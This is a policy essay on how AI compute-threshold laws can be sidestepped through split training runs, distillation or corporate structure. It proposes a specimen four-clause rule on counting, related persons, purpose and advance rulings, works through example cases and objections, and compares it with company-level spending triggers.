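According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This clause could have covered distilled models and smaller models that matched larger ones through better methods. The legislature replaced it with fixed numbers before the bill passed.

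Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 bans splitting training or includes a clause on corporate formalities, and South Korea's compute rule does not appear to do either. The closest wording is "acting in concert" in the New York and Illinois laws. It can make several companies a single developer, but it does not specify which operations a court should count.

### A specimen rule

A legislature could combine these precedents in four clauses. The wording below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

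1. **Counting.** A model's total is all the compute that trained its released weights and any earlier weights they derive from, plus the compute that generated unpublished training data for them. Each operation counts once, whoever performed it.
2. **Related persons.** Whoever releases a model above the threshold must perform the duties if its own share of the total is at least a tenth of the threshold. Its share includes the work of its affiliates, its contractors and anyone who trained the model with it under a common plan.
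3. **Purpose.** If the main benefit of a step was to keep compute out of the total, or out of someone's share, the regulator may count that compute as if nobody had taken the step. The regulator must prove this from the circumstances, and may count only operations that someone performed.
4. **Disclosure and rulings.** A developer may describe a doubtful step to the regulator before taking it and ask for a ruling within 30 days. A ruling based on complete and accurate facts binds the regulator for that model. Until the regulator answers, the developer may follow its own stated reading without penalty.

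"Release" would include offering a model through an online service, and the duties would begin once the developer could foresee a release above the threshold. The counting clause counts a shared base model once, which settles the dispute over specialists built on the same base. Unlike the cash and VAT rules, the clause has no time limit, because weights keep the effect of training however long ago it took place.

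The one-tenth share is a policy choice rather than the result of a calculation. In the EU it comes to 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 560,000 hours on an H100 chip at half its peak speed and cost roughly $1.1 million at $2 an hour, so a hobbyist will not reach it by accident. One-tenth of the American threshold would be 10^25 operations, which would cost about $11 million.

The ruling must bind the regulator because informal advice can change. From 2003, American merger staff told companies that special dividends could never be avoidance devices, but the FTC later withdrew that advice. A developer halfway through a run would need more protection than that. The clause also partly solves the problem of late duties, since the regulator can object to a step before the model is released.

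### Three cases under the rule

The specimen rule makes B responsible in the two-developer chain, where independent companies A and B bring a model to 1.19×10^25 FLOP and neither would otherwise have to report it. B's 2.9×10^24 FLOP is well above a tenth of the threshold, so it no longer matters that B stayed below a third of A's compute. A has no new duty, because the model it released was below the threshold. If B trained in two instalments, both would count towards its share.

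A longer chain can still escape the rule. Starting from A's 9.0×10^24, two strangers who each add 9×10^23 bring the model to 1.08×10^25, and neither reaches the necessary share. If they had a common plan, the rule would combine their work into a share of 1.8×10^24. Without one, the model would have no responsible developer. Someone who only averages four strangers' models would escape the rule too. Lowering the necessary share would close part of this gap but would also cover more small developers.

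The count still excludes the 9.0×10^24 FLOP that trained the discarded teacher, as it does under the Commission's guidelines, so the student's total remains 5.0×10^24. The purpose clause would not change this if the student is smaller and cheaper to run. If the student is as large as the teacher and no better, the regulator could argue that the lower count was the main benefit and raise the total to 1.4×10^25. The developer could avoid that argument by asking for a ruling first. Legislators who consider all distilled models too dangerous to leave out should cover them in the counting clause, for example by adopting one of the adjustments that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, rather than rely on a purpose test.

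An open-source fine-tuner might download a model trained with 9.9×10^24 FLOP and train it with another 2×10^23 to answer medical questions. The total, 1.01×10^25, is above the threshold, but the fine-tuner's share is only a fifth of what the rule requires. The fine-tuner can publish the model without new duties, and it needs to know only its own compute to be sure of that.

### Objections

Larger open-source modifiers would have a heavier burden. In the example, B spent perhaps $3.3 million on chips and would have to evaluate a model without having seen most of its training. The rule would be much stricter than the Commission's current guidelines when the base model is already above the threshold. A company modifying a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would become responsible after using 10^24 FLOP of its own, compared with 10^25 under the guidelines. Some companies would respond by choosing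 weaker base models or keeping their improvements private.

A legislature could reduce the burden by letting a modifier rely on the original developer's tests for anything the modifier did not change. It could also raise the required share where the base model's developer already performs the duties, since the main gap is base models that nobody had to report. These changes would make the rule longer but fairer. Without changes like these, the objection is strong enough to justify rejecting a share as low as one-tenth.

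Record-keeping is a more practical problem. B cannot calculate the model's total without A's figure, and A may be in another country or no longer exist. A legislature could require large developers to publish a compute total with their weights, but it could not easily enforce this abroad, so it should accept a documented estimate from B. Recording its own compute should add only a modest cost for a developer, because it has to track its chip use to pay for it.

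The purpose clause could also discourage ordinary engineering. A manager who distils a model just below the threshold may worry that a regulator will later call the saving in running costs a pretext. The shopkeeper in *Ratzlaf* shows how easily a purpose test can reach harmless conduct. The specimen limits this danger because the regulator has to prove that the lower count was the main benefit, and a mistake does not make the developer a criminal. Experience with mergers is mildly reassuring, since HSF Kramer describes enforcement of the avoidance rule as sporadic and confined to clear cases. But this leaves lawyers with few decisions to guide them in difficult cases, and cautious companies may give up lawful plans because they cannot get an answer.

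If the regulator cannot hire enough people to give rulings on time, a legislature would do better to leave out the purpose clause and accept the remaining gaps. The first two clauses would still decide most cases of split runs without an inquiry into motive.

### Regulating the company instead

The main alternative is to attach duties to a company once it reaches a certain size. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger based on spending in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment proposal. They argue that many risks come from how a company works as a whole, such as how it protects its weights and uses its models internally before release. A rule tied to one model can miss these risks, and a company can redesign a model more easily than it can hide its size.

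A company trigger also works better as technology changes. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient amount of compute can often replace about 99 per cent of its training compute. The specimen rule would miss that shift because it counts only training. A spending test could include the cost of running models. It would also cover a company that trains three separate models with 9×10^24 FLOP each, none of which reaches the EU threshold.

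The largest gap in a threshold based on a company's AI spending is the small company with a powerful model. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, a training run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP costs about $13.5 million, far less than the leading developers spend in a year. A threshold high enough to exempt most start-ups would also exempt the company behind this run. The rule could also impose duties on a large company whose models were all well behind the frontier. If the trigger were total revenue, as in the $500 million test for large developers in the three American states, even a retailer that spends little on AI could meet it.

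Companies can also divide themselves. HSF Kramer describes a new company in which two partners own 49 per cent each and an unrelated investor owns 2 per cent. Nobody controls the company, so a deal may escape merger review. The firm argues that regulators must accept the arrangement if the partners genuinely intend to keep it, even though they chose it to avoid filing. An AI joint venture with the same ownership could stay below a spending threshold while its two parents supplied the engineers and the chips. A company trigger would therefore need its own rule on related persons, perhaps based on financial and organisational links, as in British VAT law, rather than on control alone.

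A law can use both approaches. A company trigger is the better basis for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security, internal use and protection for whistleblowers. A duty to test a particular model and report its accidents still needs a rule that identifies the model, and a start-up that trains one model above the threshold should not be exempt from that duty because it is small.
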